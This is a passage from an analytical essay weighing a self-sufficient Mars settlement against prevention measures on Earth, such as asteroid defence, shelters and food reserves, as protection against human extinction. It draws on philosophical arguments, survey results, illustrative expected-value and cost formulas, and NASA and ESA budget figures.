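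He also replies, less convincingly, that aggression comes from natural selection, so beings no longer shaped by it would probably be more peaceful. That may be true in the distant future, but the first settlers on Mars would be ordinary people with the usual reasons for going to war.

His final, political objection is that if differences between peoples lead to war, they will also do so on Earth, where enemies are much easier to reach. He says Torres's argument, applied consistently, would justify suppressing diversity everywhere, and he points out that attempts to impose uniformity have caused some of history's worst atrocities. But Torres could answer that a government can postpone settlement without controlling how people on Earth think or live.

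In *Brightening the Skies*, his reply to Deudney, the planetary scientist Ian Crawford takes the risks of interplanetary war and totalitarian government seriously, but argues that suitable institutions may reduce them. Such institutions would have a better chance of working between Earth and Mars than between stars, because a court or an inspector could get a reply the same day.

### Does distance favour the defender?

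Nearness also makes war easier. Ćirković's argument that defenders have the advantage is strongest for wars between stars, but any settlement in the next few centuries would be within months' travel of Earth. Rendall thinks that even planets are far enough apart to give the target time to prepare. He adds that countries with little contact, such as Bolivia and Bhutan, have little to fight about. But Earth and a young settlement that relied on it for supplies would have more contact and more to fight about.

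Deudney expects beam weapons to remove the advantage of distance within the inner solar system. He suggests that giant lasers could strike across it about as quickly as missiles now cross Earth, though he accepts that even laser strikes would take longer across the greater distances of the outer solar system.

A rough calculation gives an idea of the size such a laser would need. Light spreads as it travels, so the beam makes a spot about

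spot width ≈ 2.4 × wavelength × distance ÷ mirror width

Mars is about 54.6 million km from Earth at its closest. An infrared laser with a wavelength of a millionth of a metre and a 10-metre mirror would light up a patch there about 13 km wide. At one gigawatt, the output of a large power station, the beam would add only about 1% to the sunlight on that patch. At the same power, a mirror 1 km wide would shrink the patch to about 130 metres and make the beam about 120 times as bright as Martian sunlight. That could wreck solar panels and radiators, though people under metres of rock would not feel it directly.

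Such a weapon is physically possible, but other governments could see a kilometre-wide mirror under construction and attack it first. One reader of Rendall's post suggests the target could also protect itself with a much smaller mirror. A sudden laser attack therefore looks less likely than Deudney fears.

If a settlement still depended on Earth, an attacker might only need to cut off its deliveries or send it a harmful software update, rather than use a laser. Distance from Earth would give the settlers little protection until they could make their own equipment and control their own computers.

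### More worlds, more people who could cause a disaster

Jordan Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, expects attackers to have the advantage eventually. Nuclear weapons, for example, could destroy within an hour a country that took centuries to build. Stone thinks that at the limits of technology, some weapons would be impossible to defend against. Candidates include self-replicating machines that hunt for life and deliberately triggered vacuum collapse (also called vacuum decay). Stone gives even odds that vacuum collapse is possible, while Ćirković regards the idea that empty space is unstable as pure speculation.

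If such weapons exist, each new world adds people who could use them. Let q be the chance that any one world starts a catastrophe that destroys all of them in a given century. With n worlds, the shared risk is

c = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose that q is 0.1% and that each world also has a 1% chance of a purely local loss. The total chance of extinction per century is then 1.1% with one world, 0.21% with two, 0.30% with three and 1.0% with ten. Two worlds are the safest number in this example, and ten are only slightly safer than one.

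Harry also thinks that scattering people among many stars would do more harm through conflict than good as a hedge. He argues that astronomical events are predictable and the development of civilisations is not. The ageing of a star is predictable, but a gamma-ray burst travels at the speed of light, so it arrives with little or no warning.

A reply to Stone suggests that probes flying apart at close to the speed of light could put some of humanity's descendants beyond the reach of any shared catastrophe. The descendants would have to travel so far that the expansion of the universe kept the disaster from ever reaching them, because a disaster moving at the speed of light would otherwise eventually catch any slower ship.

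Stone would ban interstellar travel until a government can detect and stop every such weapon in every star system, and admits that this sounds authoritarian. Such a government would also create a shared danger of the kind Ord describes, because nobody could escape it by moving to another world if it became a tyranny.

These arguments give little reason to oppose a small town on Mars. A town with about 20 megawatts of power and regular deliveries of computer chips could hardly threaten Earth, but it also could not survive for long without Earth. The factories, ships and power stations that would make a settlement independent could also be used to make weapons, so a settlement would become more capable of attacking Earth as it became more capable of surviving without it.

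## Saving people now or securing the survival of civilisation

Prevention protects both the people on Earth and civilisation, while a self-sufficient settlement could preserve civilisation even if everyone on Earth died. Choosing between them is hard only because prevention may fail and a settlement may be the more reliable way to keep civilisation going. The choice then depends partly on how much civilisation's survival is worth beyond the lives of the people who would die.

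### Parfit's comparison

The British philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known version of this question. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He asks whether the step from peace to the 99% war is worse than the step from the 99% war to extinction.

Parfit expected most people to say that the step from peace to the 99% war is worse than the step from that war to extinction. If only deaths count, they are right. With today's population, about 8.1 billion people would die in the first step and another 82 million in the second. But Parfit believed that the second step was "very much greater".

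His reason is the length of the future. Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If those billion years were a single day, 5,000 years of civilisation would take up less than half a second. Humanity could still have the rest of that time after a war that killed 99% of people, but not after extinction.

Parfit thought two very different groups would agree with him. Classical utilitarians would regret the loss of all the happiness future people could have had. Others, who care little about the sum of happiness but a great deal about science, art and progress towards a just world, would regret that the highest achievements in these areas were never reached.

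By this reasoning, a Mars settlement that outlived Earth could avert most of the loss while saving very few people. A city of a million would hold about 0.01% of humanity, far less than the 1% who survive Parfit's war. But the result, like Baum's moral weight for a collapse, depends on whether the survivors have a long future. Settlers who outlived Earth by only a few decades would preserve little of what Parfit valued.

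### Do people agree with Parfit?

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's guess about other people's views. They asked participants to rank three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everybody. Most ranked them in that order. Those participants then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying or between 80% and 100% dying.

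Other participants, chosen at random, saw one of four altered versions:

- The catastrophe kills zebras instead of people.
- The catastrophe leaves people unable to have children instead of killing them.
- A reminder asks participants to consider the long-term consequences, and explains that humanity could recover from the 80% catastrophe but not from extinction.
- If humanity survives, it eventually enjoys a very long future without war, crime or depression.

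The table gives the share of participants who thought the step to extinction was the greater, among those who gave the expected ranking.

| Version | British public (1,251 people) | US public (855) | Oxford students (196) | People who put existential risk first (71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | Not asked | Not asked |
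| Reminder | 50% | 39% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was therefore right that most people disagree with him. The researchers changed 99% to 80% so that recovery would seem more plausible. This should have led more people to agree with him, because it makes a long future after the catastrophe more likely and leaves more survivors who would die in an extinction. Even so, fewer than a quarter of the British and American participants agreed with him when they saw the original version.

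Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims and overlook the long term. More participants thought extinction was the greater step when the victims were zebras, or when people became sterile instead of dying, although the American result for sterility was small enough to be chance. A reminder to consider the long term was enough to roughly double the share in both countries. Participants' answers also depended on how good they thought the future would be. That matters for Mars, because the first generations would live underground with scarce supplies, far from the very good future in the experiment.

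The people in the last column came from an effective altruism newsletter and online groups devoted to reducing existential risk, so their answers are no surprise. But the answers show how much the people most concerned with human extinction differ from the public, whose taxes would pay for most protection.

Newer surveys find that people think extinction is bad but would not put preventing it first. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), 63% of one American sample agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority. But when another American sample ranked eight issues, reducing that risk came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5% and thought it would have to reach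 30% for prevention to become the top priority. For Chinese participants, the medians were 15% and 40%.

The researchers then taught some participants to multiply the probability of a disaster by the harm it would do, but this did not change their priorities. Although surveys cannot establish how bad extinction would be, they suggest that a government would struggle to keep voters' support for a settlement whose main purpose was to prevent human extinction. It might have as much trouble with an asteroid defence justified on the same grounds.

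### Why extinction might be worse than the deaths it causes

Billions of people will die over the next century even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and before their time. The deaths alone therefore do not explain what is special about extinction, as Mogensen (2023) argues in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*. The key difference seems to be that extinction would leave no survivors, though philosophers disagree about why that matters.

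One answer is that it matters because of the people who would never be born. On the *total view*, an outcome is better the more wellbeing it contains, so every additional happy life counts. Gottlieb gives a rough idea of the numbers. If humanity has a 1% chance of lasting another billion years, with 10 billion people in each century, the expected number of future people is

1% × 10 million centuries × 10 billion = 10¹⁵

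That is about 120,000 times the number alive today. The total view implies what Parfit called the *repugnant conclusion*, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. But the long term still matters most if we judge by average wellbeing, because most of the people in the average have yet to be born.

*Person-affecting views* hold that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for somebody. As the philosopher John Broome explains the reasoning, if a person had never lived, there would have been nobody for whom that was worse. On a strict version of this view, the 10¹⁵ unborn people add nothing to the case against extinction. Gottlieb finds it implausible that creating a happy life has no value. He points out that the future is still enormously important on a moderate version, which gives some value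 to creating happy lives but less than to improving the lives of existing people.

Another answer starts with people alive now. Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, asks his audience to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan but that an asteroid will destroy Earth thirty days after they die. He thinks that few people would be indifferent, even though they would not be there to see it, and that many would lose interest in what they were doing. A scientist looking for a cure for cancer might stop, since the cure could be decades away and would help patients only briefly.

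This story is horrifying partly because the listener's family and friends would die early. To remove that element, Scheffler borrows the plot of P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which no woman has given birth for more than 25 years. Everyone alive could live out their natural lives, yet he thinks the coming end of humanity would still appal them. He concludes that much of what people do matters to them only because they expect others, including strangers, to live after them.

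Scheffler admits that he is guessing how people would react. The sterility version of the experiment only weakly supports his guess. Most participants thought it a bigger step for 80% of people to lose the ability to have children than for the remaining 20% to lose it as well, although humanity would end only if everyone lost it. They may have been thinking of the couples who wanted children.

If Scheffler is right, a self-sufficient settlement would benefit people on Earth even if no catastrophe ever came, because they could be more confident that others would carry on their work. A cancer researcher who sent her results to Mars could hope that somebody there would finish her research. But Scheffler also describes how much people want particular things to outlast them, such as their families, communities and traditions, few of which a distant settlement could preserve.

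The philosopher Johann Frick gives a third answer in *On the survival of humanity* (2020). He contrasts the aim of creating as many happy lives as possible with the idea that humanity is valuable in itself, and that the right response to that value is to try to sustain it. Similarly, someone who protects a great painting is not trying to maximise the number of paintings. On Frick's view, a settlement of a few thousand people might preserve most of what matters, provided it lasted, whereas on the total view its population would have to grow into the billions, probably by resettling Earth.

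Elizabeth Finneron-Burns rejects all these grounds for calling extinction wrong. She is a contractualist, so she thinks an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably object, on their own behalf, to any rule that allowed it. She considers four possible objections to human extinction: it would prevent people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or early death, and cause them psychological suffering. In her view, only the harms to existing people count, because people who never exist cannot object to anything, and the loss of civilisation gives no particular person grounds to object on their own behalf.

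Her view strongly favours prevention. A government that could have stopped an asteroid and did nothing would have wronged 8.2 billion people, and a city on Mars would not remove their complaint. At most, the city might ease their distress if they saw the disaster coming. Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, reply to both Finneron-Burns and Frick that people who might exist in future may have claims on those alive now. If they do, a failure to preserve humanity could also wrong these possible people.

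In *Against the Supposed Obligation to Prolong the Human Species*, Ian Stoner (2024), who had earlier argued against settling Mars, rejects the idea that people have a duty to make their species last as long as possible. He imagines Bea, an explorer stranded on a planet of gentle, intelligent, lobster-like animals. Her brain waves are killing them and thousands of other species, and she can save them only by dying. Stoner thinks she should die to save them. He argues that humans are doing similar damage to life on Earth and should let their species end by having no more children.

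The story shows that somebody can prefer an early end to humanity without hating people. It is less convincing as advice for Earth, because the planet in the story recovers once Bea is gone, whereas if humans died out, Earth's wild animals would lose the only species that can deflect an asteroid. An impact would kill the animals Stoner wants to protect as well as people, so even someone who accepts his conclusion has good reason to prevent one. That person would have no reason, however, to settle Mars to prolong humanity's survival.

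### The trade-off in numbers

Suppose a catastrophe has a 0.1% chance of happening this century and would kill all 8.2 billion people on Earth. A government can fund either prevention, which would halve that chance, or a space settlement, which would have a 90% chance of surviving after everyone on Earth had died. Suppose also that the two cost the same and would be ready at the same time, although this assumption is generous to the settlement.

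Let S be the value of civilisation's survival beyond the lives lost, measured in lives. Then

expected benefit of prevention = 0.0005 × (8.2 billion + S)

expected benefit of settlement = 0.001 × 0.9 × S = 0.0009 × S

Prevention saves an average of 4.1 million of the people on Earth, plus its share of S. The settlement saves none of them but protects more of S. It is the better choice if

0.0004 × S > 4.1 million, so S > 10.25 billion

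So the settlement is the better choice only if civilisation's survival is worth more than about 10 billion lives, on top of those lost on Earth. The 0.1% doesn't affect this threshold, because it multiplies both benefits equally.

Ten billion lives is a low threshold for anyone who gives future people full weight, because it is roughly the number of people who would live in one more century. Thorstad's model gives a future of four centuries if the risk is 20% a century, and even that would pass the threshold. Gottlieb's figure of 10¹⁵ is about 100,000 times the threshold. For someone who strictly holds a person-affecting view, S might be close to zero, and prevention is clearly better.

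But a large S does not automatically favour settlement. If prevention removes a fraction f of the risk and the settlement has a probability q of carrying on, the settlement is better when

S > f × 8.2 billion ÷ (q − f)

and if q is no greater than f, it is never better. The table shows the threshold for several combinations.

| Settlement's chance of carrying on | Prevention removes a tenth of the risk | Prevention removes half | Prevention removes nine-tenths |
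|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.0 billion | 10 billion | Never better |
| 60% | 1.6 billion | 41 billion | Never better |
| 30% | 4.1 billion | Never better | Never better |
| 5% | Never better | Never better | Never better |

Someone who cares only about the distant future should choose whichever measure is more likely to avert extinction, and which one that is is a factual question. However much the future is worth, good prevention is a better choice than a settlement that would probably fail without Earth. Nobody can yet prevent supereruptions, so even a poor settlement can offer more protection against them than trying to prevent the eruption. The settlement would then have to be compared with food reserves and refuges on Earth.

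The calculation also treats the settlers' future as equal in value to the future of an undamaged Earth, which is doubtful. A Martian city that stayed at a million people, each living for 80 years, would take about 800,000 years to produce 10 billion lives. With the figures in the example, prevention is better if the settlers' future is worth less than five-ninths of the undamaged Earth's, no matter how large both futures are.

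Most catastrophes would leave many survivors on Earth, and a settlement would save nobody from such catastrophes. Suppose there is also a 1% chance this century of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, or 820 million people. If the same prevention programme halves that chance too, it saves another 4.1 million people on average, and the threshold for S doubles to 20.5 billion.

With a 90% settlement and prevention that halves the extinction risk, the threshold rises by 2.5 billion for every extra million people that spending on Earth is expected to save. Food reserves that halved the estimated 20 million deaths a century from volcanic cooling would save 10 million people. If the programme could include them at no extra cost, the threshold would rise by 25 billion, to about 45 billion.

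These additions could change the mind of someone who cares mainly about the next few generations, but they hardly matter to someone who accepts Gottlieb's figure of 10¹⁵, because 45 billion is still less than a twenty-thousandth of it. Even someone who gave each future life a ten-thousandth of the weight of a present one would choose the settlement, if it really had a 90% chance of surviving and its future were comparable to Earth's.

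### Who would be saved?

The calculation counts lives without regard to whose they are. The anthropologist John Traphagan titled a 2019 article "Which humanity would space colonization save?" In 2023 the philosopher Konrad Szocik, writing about social exclusion in plans for settlement, asked of space refuges, "A refuge for whom?" Traphagan and four co-authors argued in 2021 that the direct beneficiaries of a settlement would be the settlers and their descendants. A settlement would not save people on Earth from a disaster that destroyed civilisation there, though they might die more easily knowing that the species would go on.

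Ćirković (2026), in *We the Living*, replies angrily to such questions. He argues that humanity is one biological species, so there are no separate "humanities" to choose between. Nobody would ask which humanity a cataclysm would destroy, since it would obviously destroy all of it, and he thinks asking which humanity to save is just as empty. In his view, people should find out whether a refuge works before discussing who should live there. He also notes that the critics attack settlement without examining any procedure for choosing settlers.

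The comparison with a cataclysm fails because a settlement requires choosing who gets a place, and a disaster that kills everyone involves no such choice. A settlement with a million places would have one for every 8,200 of the world's 8.2 billion people. Most people could not afford a seat at Musk's target price of $200,000.

Ćirković also compares a settlement to a lifeboat and suggests that nobody in a shipwreck would ask who it was for. But people did ask after the *Titanic* sank in 1912. About 62% of first-class passengers survived, compared with only about 25% of third-class passengers. Governments responded to the sinking by agreeing that ships should carry enough lifeboats for everyone on board, but no planned settlement could hold everyone on Earth.

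Ćirković's analogy with smallpox is more interesting. The United States had its last natural outbreak in 1949, yet a person in Chicago in the 1970s could see that eradicating the disease in Bengal was good for humanity. Ćirković thinks it would have been immoral to object that the main beneficiaries lived somewhere else. This is a fair reply to the claim that a project must benefit everybody directly. However, eradication also protected Chicago from imported cases. Ćirković answers that space settlement could benefit people on Earth too, because anyone has some chance of moving to a colony, and an advanced colony could help survivors on Earth after a collapse. The second argument, which Sandberg also made, is stronger, but it applies only if there are survivors to help.

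He also argues that people can benefit from a settlement without joining it, just as he enjoys the Bolshoi Ballet without being able to dance. Scheffler's account strengthens this argument, because much of what people on Earth care about may depend on their confidence that humanity will continue. But asteroid defence and food reserves would support the same confidence and also protect people on Earth.

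An ambiguity in the word "humanity" underlies the quarrel. Finneron-Burns (2024) observes in *‘Humanity’* that philosophers use the word in many different ways without clear agreement. A few hundred settlers with varied ancestry might be enough to save humanity in the sense of the biological species. But if the word means the world's languages, arts and ways of life, almost all of it would be lost with Earth, and the choice of settlers would decide what remained. Ćirković says that biological survival has to come first because culture depends on it. That is true, but people choosing the first settlers would be making the biological and cultural decisions at the same time.

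Selecting settlers fairly could answer part of the objection. Jebari proposes filling underground shelters by lottery, which could work for a settlement too, with free passage for winners who wanted to go. Poor people would have the same chance as rich people, but everyone who lost the draw would still be unprotected. Asteroid deflection needs no selection because it protects everyone on Earth.

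## Comparing cost and timing

The comparison in lives assumed that prevention and settlement would cost the same and be ready at the same time. But a settlement would take decades to become independent and would cost far more than a search for asteroids. Turyshev gives separate formulas for the delay and the difference in cost.

### A settlement that comes too late

A settlement finished after the catastrophe prevents nothing. To allow for this, Turyshev takes the chance that the catastrophe happens at each date, multiplies it by the chance that the settlement could carry on alone from then, and adds up the results. In yearly steps,

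reduction in extinction risk = f(1) × q(1) + f(2) × q(2) + … + f(T) × q(T)

where f(t) is the chance that the catastrophe happens in year t, q(t) is the settlement's chance of surviving it, and T is the number of years considered.

In his example, a catastrophe that would kill everyone on Earth has a 1% chance of happening over a century, or about 0.01% a year. The settlement cannot survive alone for the first 30 years and has a 90% chance of doing so after that. The first 30 years contribute nothing, so

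reduction = 70 × 0.01% × 0.9 = 0.63 percentage points

A settlement ready on the first day would give 0.90 points. Turyshev chose these inputs to show the method, not to estimate the risk or any settlement's reliability.

The table extends the example to other dates and to a less reliable settlement.

| Years until the settlement is independent | Reduction with a 90% chance of surviving | Reduction with a 60% chance |
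|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 points | 0.60 points |
| 30 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| 50 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 70 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

A measure on Earth that halved the risk from the start would remove 0.50 points. To match it within the century, the 90% settlement would have to become independent within about 44 years and the 60% settlement within about 17.

Those dates would be hard to meet. Turyshev calculates that a settlement whose capacity grows by 5% a year, after replacing what wears out, takes 46 years to grow tenfold. At that rate, growing from 1,000 residents to a million would take 138 years, and even at 10% a year it would take 69. *Discounting, Buck-Passing, and Existential Risk Mitigation* (Gottlieb, 2022) cites a study by Kevin Cannon and Daniel Britt which found that a million people on Mars would need at least a century to become self-sufficient in food. That estimate assumes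 a diet of plants, insects and food grown from cells, and about 14,500 km of farm tunnels.

A one-century horizon understates the benefit of slow projects. Over two centuries at the same yearly risk, a 90% effective settlement that took 100 years to finish would remove about 0.9 percentage points of risk, nearly as much as the 1.0 points from halving the risk throughout. The example also assumes that the risk is spread evenly over time. If half of the century's 1% fell in the first 30 years, as it might in Thorstad's "time of perils", a settlement finished after 30 years would remove only 0.45 points over the century instead of 0.63.

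### When the extra cost is worth paying

Turyshev's second formula compares a settlement with an alternative, which could be prevention or some form of resilience on Earth. The settlement is the better choice if

V × p × (q − e) + (Bₛ − Bₐ) > Cₛ − Cₐ

Here p is the probability of the catastrophe, q is the settlement's chance of surviving it, and e is the share of the risk that the alternative removes. V is the value, in money, of avoiding the loss of humanity. B is other benefits and C is lifetime costs, with s for the settlement and a for the alternative. In words, the extra protection and side benefits must together be worth more than the extra cost.

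Suppose that the side benefits are equal, that the alternative removes half the risk, and that the settlement's extra cost is a thousandth of V. With a 90% chance of surviving, the settlement is worth its cost if

p > 0.001 ÷ (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.25%

With a 60% chance, the required probability rises to 0.001 ÷ (0.6 − 0.5), or 1%. Cutting the settlement's chance by a third quadruples the required probability because only the settlement's advantage over the alternative can justify its extra cost, and that advantage has shrunk from 40 percentage points to 10. At 50% or below, protection alone cannot justify a more expensive settlement.

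These inputs are also illustrative, and they assume that both measures are ready immediately. For an unfinished settlement, Turyshev says to use the timing formula as well. With a 30-year wait, the 90% settlement averages 63% over the century, so the required probability rises from 0.25% to about 0.77%. The 60% settlement averages 42%, less than the alternative's 50%, so the alternative is better however likely the catastrophe is.

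The formula uses the same V for both measures, although prevention would also save the people on Earth, so those lives have to be counted among prevention's other benefits. Any danger that settlement adds, such as war between worlds, has to be subtracted from settlement's claimed protection.

### What protection costs

NASA's annual spending on planetary defence against asteroids and comets grew 40-fold between 2009 and around 2019, to $150 million, according to The Planetary Society's *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%*. For fiscal year 2026, NASA requested $304 million, including $266 million for the NEO Surveyor telescope, according to its *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025). Congress gave the telescope $300 million, according to Kiraly's *You just saved NASA's budget* (2026). The whole mission costs $1.2 billion, according to The Space Review. The 2026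 request projected that planetary defence spending would fall to $81 million in fiscal year 2028, when NASA would have paid for most of the telescope.

European governments have committed €955 million over three years to the European Space Agency's Space Safety programme, according to ESA's *Boost in funding expands Space Safety programme* (2025). The money pays for Ramses, a joint mission with Japan that will fly beside the asteroid Apophis as it passes Earth in 2029, but it also pays for work on solar storms and space debris.

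Nobody has published a full costing of a self-sufficient settlement that is nearly as detailed as these budgets. Nick D and Rob S (2019), in *[ACC] Should We Colonize Space To Mitigate X-Risk?*, quote Musk's estimate of $100 billion to $10 trillion for a self-sustaining civilisation of a million people on Mars, and scale it down to 16,000 people, which gives $1.6 billion to $160 billion. Both ranges cover only transport, and scaling down in proportion assumes that 16,000 people could run the same industries as a million.

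Turyshev's figure of 30,000 tonnes of equipment for 1,000 residents leads to a different estimate. Shipping that equipment would cost $60 billion at $2,000 per kilogram, the future price that Kite and colleagues assumed for cargo to Mars, or $3 trillion at today's advertised price of about $100,000 per kilogram. Shipping replacements would add about $3 billion a year at the lower price until the settlers could make their own.

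For a shelter on Earth, Nick D and Rob S start from a building the size of the Pentagon, which cost about $1 billion in today's money and has room for 4,000 families, or $62,500 per person. Jebari's estimate is $20 billion for 150 people, or more than $130 million each. The actual cost per person is probably between these figures, because an office building is not sealed and has no farm or reactor, and Jebari's figure is deliberately high.

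| Measure | Estimated cost | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| NEO Surveyor | $1.2 billion | Deflecting anything it finds |
| Shelter for 16,000 people (Nick D and Rob S) | $1 billion | Food production, power and medical care |
| Shelter for 150 people (Jebari) | Up to $20 billion | Running costs |
| Equipment for 1,000 people on Mars | $60 billion to $3 trillion | Making the equipment and replacing it |
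| City of a million on Mars (Musk) | $100 billion to $10 trillion | Everything except transport |

### A rough test of value for money

Governments pay for most of asteroid defence only if they need it, an advantage that these prices don't reflect. The remaining chance of an impact by an asteroid over 1 km is about 1 in 120,000 a century. If stopping one took a $10 billion mission, the expected cost over the century would be about $83,000. If such an impact would kill a tenth of humanity, which is disputed, and NEO Surveyor let people prevent half of the remaining risk, it would save about 3,400 lives on average, at $350,000 each. This estimate leaves out the smaller asteroids that are NEO Surveyor's main targets.

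The telescope would do very little about extinction, so a settlement is better compared with a shelter. Suppose that Ord's 1 in 10,000 natural risk per century is all extinction risk. Turyshev's 90% settlement, ready after 30 years, would remove 0.0063 percentage points of it. Shipping would cost about $150 billion at the lower price, counting 30 years of replacements. A $20 billion shelter that was ready now and had a 50% chance of saving humanity would remove 0.005 points. The cost of removing a thousandth of a point is then

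settlement: $150 billion ÷ 6.3 ≈ $24 billion

shelter: $20 billion ÷ 5 = $4 billion

The shelter is about six times better value, even though the comparison assumes a generous chance of success for the settlement and leaves out the cost of the equipment itself. The settlement would be better value if the shelter's chance of success were below about 8%. Beckstead's doubts about refuges suggest that it might be, but most of them would also lower the settlement's chance.

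The settlement could still be worth its extra cost even though the shelter is better value for money. Suppose keeping humanity going is worth $8.2 quadrillion, or $1 million for every person now alive. The settlement's extra $130 billion is about 0.0016% of that, and under Turyshev's formula it would be worth paying if the chance of the catastrophe were more than about 1 in 8,200. Ord's figure for natural risk is slightly too low, but it would be high enough for someone who valued the future twice as much. But if the settlement's chance of surviving were 60%, it would protect less than the shelter over the century, and the extra cost would not be justified no matter how much someone valued the future. For anyone who cares a great deal about the long-term future, the price therefore matters much less than whether the settlement would work.

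### Whether the two compete for money

Gottlieb describes the choice as a *knapsack problem*, in which people with a fixed budget should pick the set of projects that together reduce risk the most. An expensive settlement could then crowd out several cheaper measures. He accepts that this is a serious worry but thinks falling launch costs leave the question open. He cites a twentyfold fall in the price of reaching low Earth orbit, to $2,720 per kilogram on SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, though reaching Mars costs far more.

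Settlement and prevention have not competed much for NASA's budget so far. For fiscal year 2026, Congress gave NEO Surveyor more than the White House had requested and provided $10.6 billion for exploration systems, mainly the rockets and landers for the Moon. Of this, $2.8 billion came from a separate law, and Kiraly credits that money with letting Congress protect science without cutting other programmes. The exploration budget was about 35 times the planetary defence request, so moving about 3% of it would have doubled planetary defence funding.

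The White House's request for 2027 looked more like a trade-off between exploration and planetary defence. It would have raised exploration by 9%, to $8.5 billion, and cut planetary science, which includes planetary defence, by 26%, to $1.9 billion, according to the House Science Committee's *A Review of the President's Budget Request* (2026). *NASA science faces 'very serious threat' from new White House budget* reports that the request also contained $438 million for "Mars Technology", with little detail. That is more than NASA had requested for all of planetary defence in 2026. But most of the cuts were unrelated to Mars. The request would have shrunk NASA's total budget by 23%, to what Dreier (2026), in *The FY 2027 NASA budget request*, calls its lowest level in 66 years after inflation.

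Appropriators in Congress resisted, and the House bill kept NASA's total unchanged and included $283.7 million for NEO Surveyor (Villafranca, 2026, *FY2027 Appropriations Update*). In November a Senate subcommittee proposed slightly more for NASA than its 2026 funding, but Congress had not yet agreed on a final budget (Smith, 2026, *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027*).

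Private money is harder to redirect than public money. If Musk gave up on settling space, nothing would oblige him to spend the money on grain stores instead. However, SpaceX's plans draw on public funds too. NASA's 2026 budget included $2 billion for the programme that pays SpaceX and Blue Origin to build lunar landers. Settlement and prevention also need many of the same engineers and launch sites, which may be scarcer than money.

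Settlement and prevention both benefit from better rockets, so some spending on settlement helps prevention even if nobody ever lives on Mars. But as Turyshev notes, cheaper deliveries would give settlers even less reason to build their own industry.

### Paying for early experiments

People who doubt that a settlement is worth building might still pay to find out whether it could work. A small payment now lets them decide later with better information, a benefit economists call *option value*. Turyshev thinks research and repairable equipment can have both option value and scientific value long before any settlement could serve as a refuge. He recommends long trials of sealed habitats on Earth and orbital studies of health at different levels of gravity.

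Suppose, for illustration, that $5 billion of experiments over 15 years would reveal whether children can grow up healthy in Martian gravity, and that the chance of a good result is 50%. Starting a $150 billion settlement immediately would have a 50% chance of wasting the money, an average loss of $75 billion. Waiting for the results avoids that loss, but after a good result the settlement would be 15 years late. In Turyshev's example of a 1% risk, that delay reduces protection by 0.135 percentage points.

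Engineers could improve rockets and life support during the experiments, so the choice need not be all or nothing. Some of this work, such as research on sealed farms, would help shelters on Earth even if the experiments went badly, though rotating habitats and lunar factories would be harder to reuse.

### Gottlieb on discounting and passing the buck

Gottlieb doubts that democracies would ever pay for a settlement as a hedge, even if it were a good investment. One reason is *discounting*, giving a benefit less weight the later it comes. At a discount rate r, a benefit t years away counts for

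present value = future value ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ

At 5% a year, a person's wellbeing a century from now counts for only 0.76% as much as the same wellbeing today.

Discounting can reverse Turyshev's comparison. Without it, the settlement that is ready after 30 years is worth 0.63 points, compared with 0.50 for a measure that halves the risk immediately. The immediate measure is worth more at any discount rate above about 1.3% a year, and about two and a half times as much at 5%.

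Gottlieb thinks it is wrong to value people's wellbeing less just because they live later. He borrows an example from the economist Tyler Cowen and Derek Parfit, in which that reasoning could justify someone's death from cancer at 25 because Cleopatra wanted a second dessert. One sound reason to discount future benefits is that humanity might not survive to receive them. The Stern Review, a 2006 report on the economics of climate change, used a discount rate of 0.1% a year for this risk, which is too low to reverse the comparison.

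But his argument is about how people behave. In a 1992 telephone survey, respondents treated saving one life today as equal to saving 45 lives in 100 years, which implies a discount rate of almost 4% a year. A later study found ratios of up to 243 to 1. When the psychologist Shane Frederick let people fill in their own number, the median was only 3.2 to 1, so the result depends heavily on how the question is asked. Gottlieb replies that people may care less about strangers than about those close to them, regardless of when the strangers live, and future Martians would be both strangers and distant in time.

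The other reason is *buck-passing*. A country that reduces the risk of extinction pays the whole cost, but most of the benefit goes to other countries and to people not yet born. The United States has about 4.5% of the world's population, so it would receive a small share even of the benefit to people alive now. Each generation would therefore prefer the next one to build the settlement, and the next will reason the same way. Future people cannot pressure anyone to contribute the way countries can pressure each other.

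Both problems affect prevention too, but less severely. A telescope takes years to build rather than generations, and it helps protect the taxpayers who fund it. NASA's planetary defence budget has grown since 2009, which fits this explanation. Voters show less interest in sending people into space. In a survey reported by The Space Review, 12% of respondents considered returning astronauts to the Moon a top priority, and 11% said the same of sending them to Mars.

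One solution would be to justify a settlement by its earlier benefits, such as mining helium-3 on the Moon to fuel fusion power. Gottlieb replies that a mine needs only a small outpost, and that once the mine was profitable, its owners would have the same reasons as everyone else to delay building a city. The same objection applies to Musk's proposed lunar satellite factories, unless they need a large permanent population.

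The Apollo programme may be weak evidence that democracies can pay for ambitious space projects, because Gottlieb attributes its funding to rivalry with the Soviet Union, which voters could see for themselves. He puts the programme's cost at $264 billion in recent dollars, and NASA's share of federal spending peaked at 4.4% in 1966. By 1972, more than 60% of Americans in one survey thought the country was spending too much on space.

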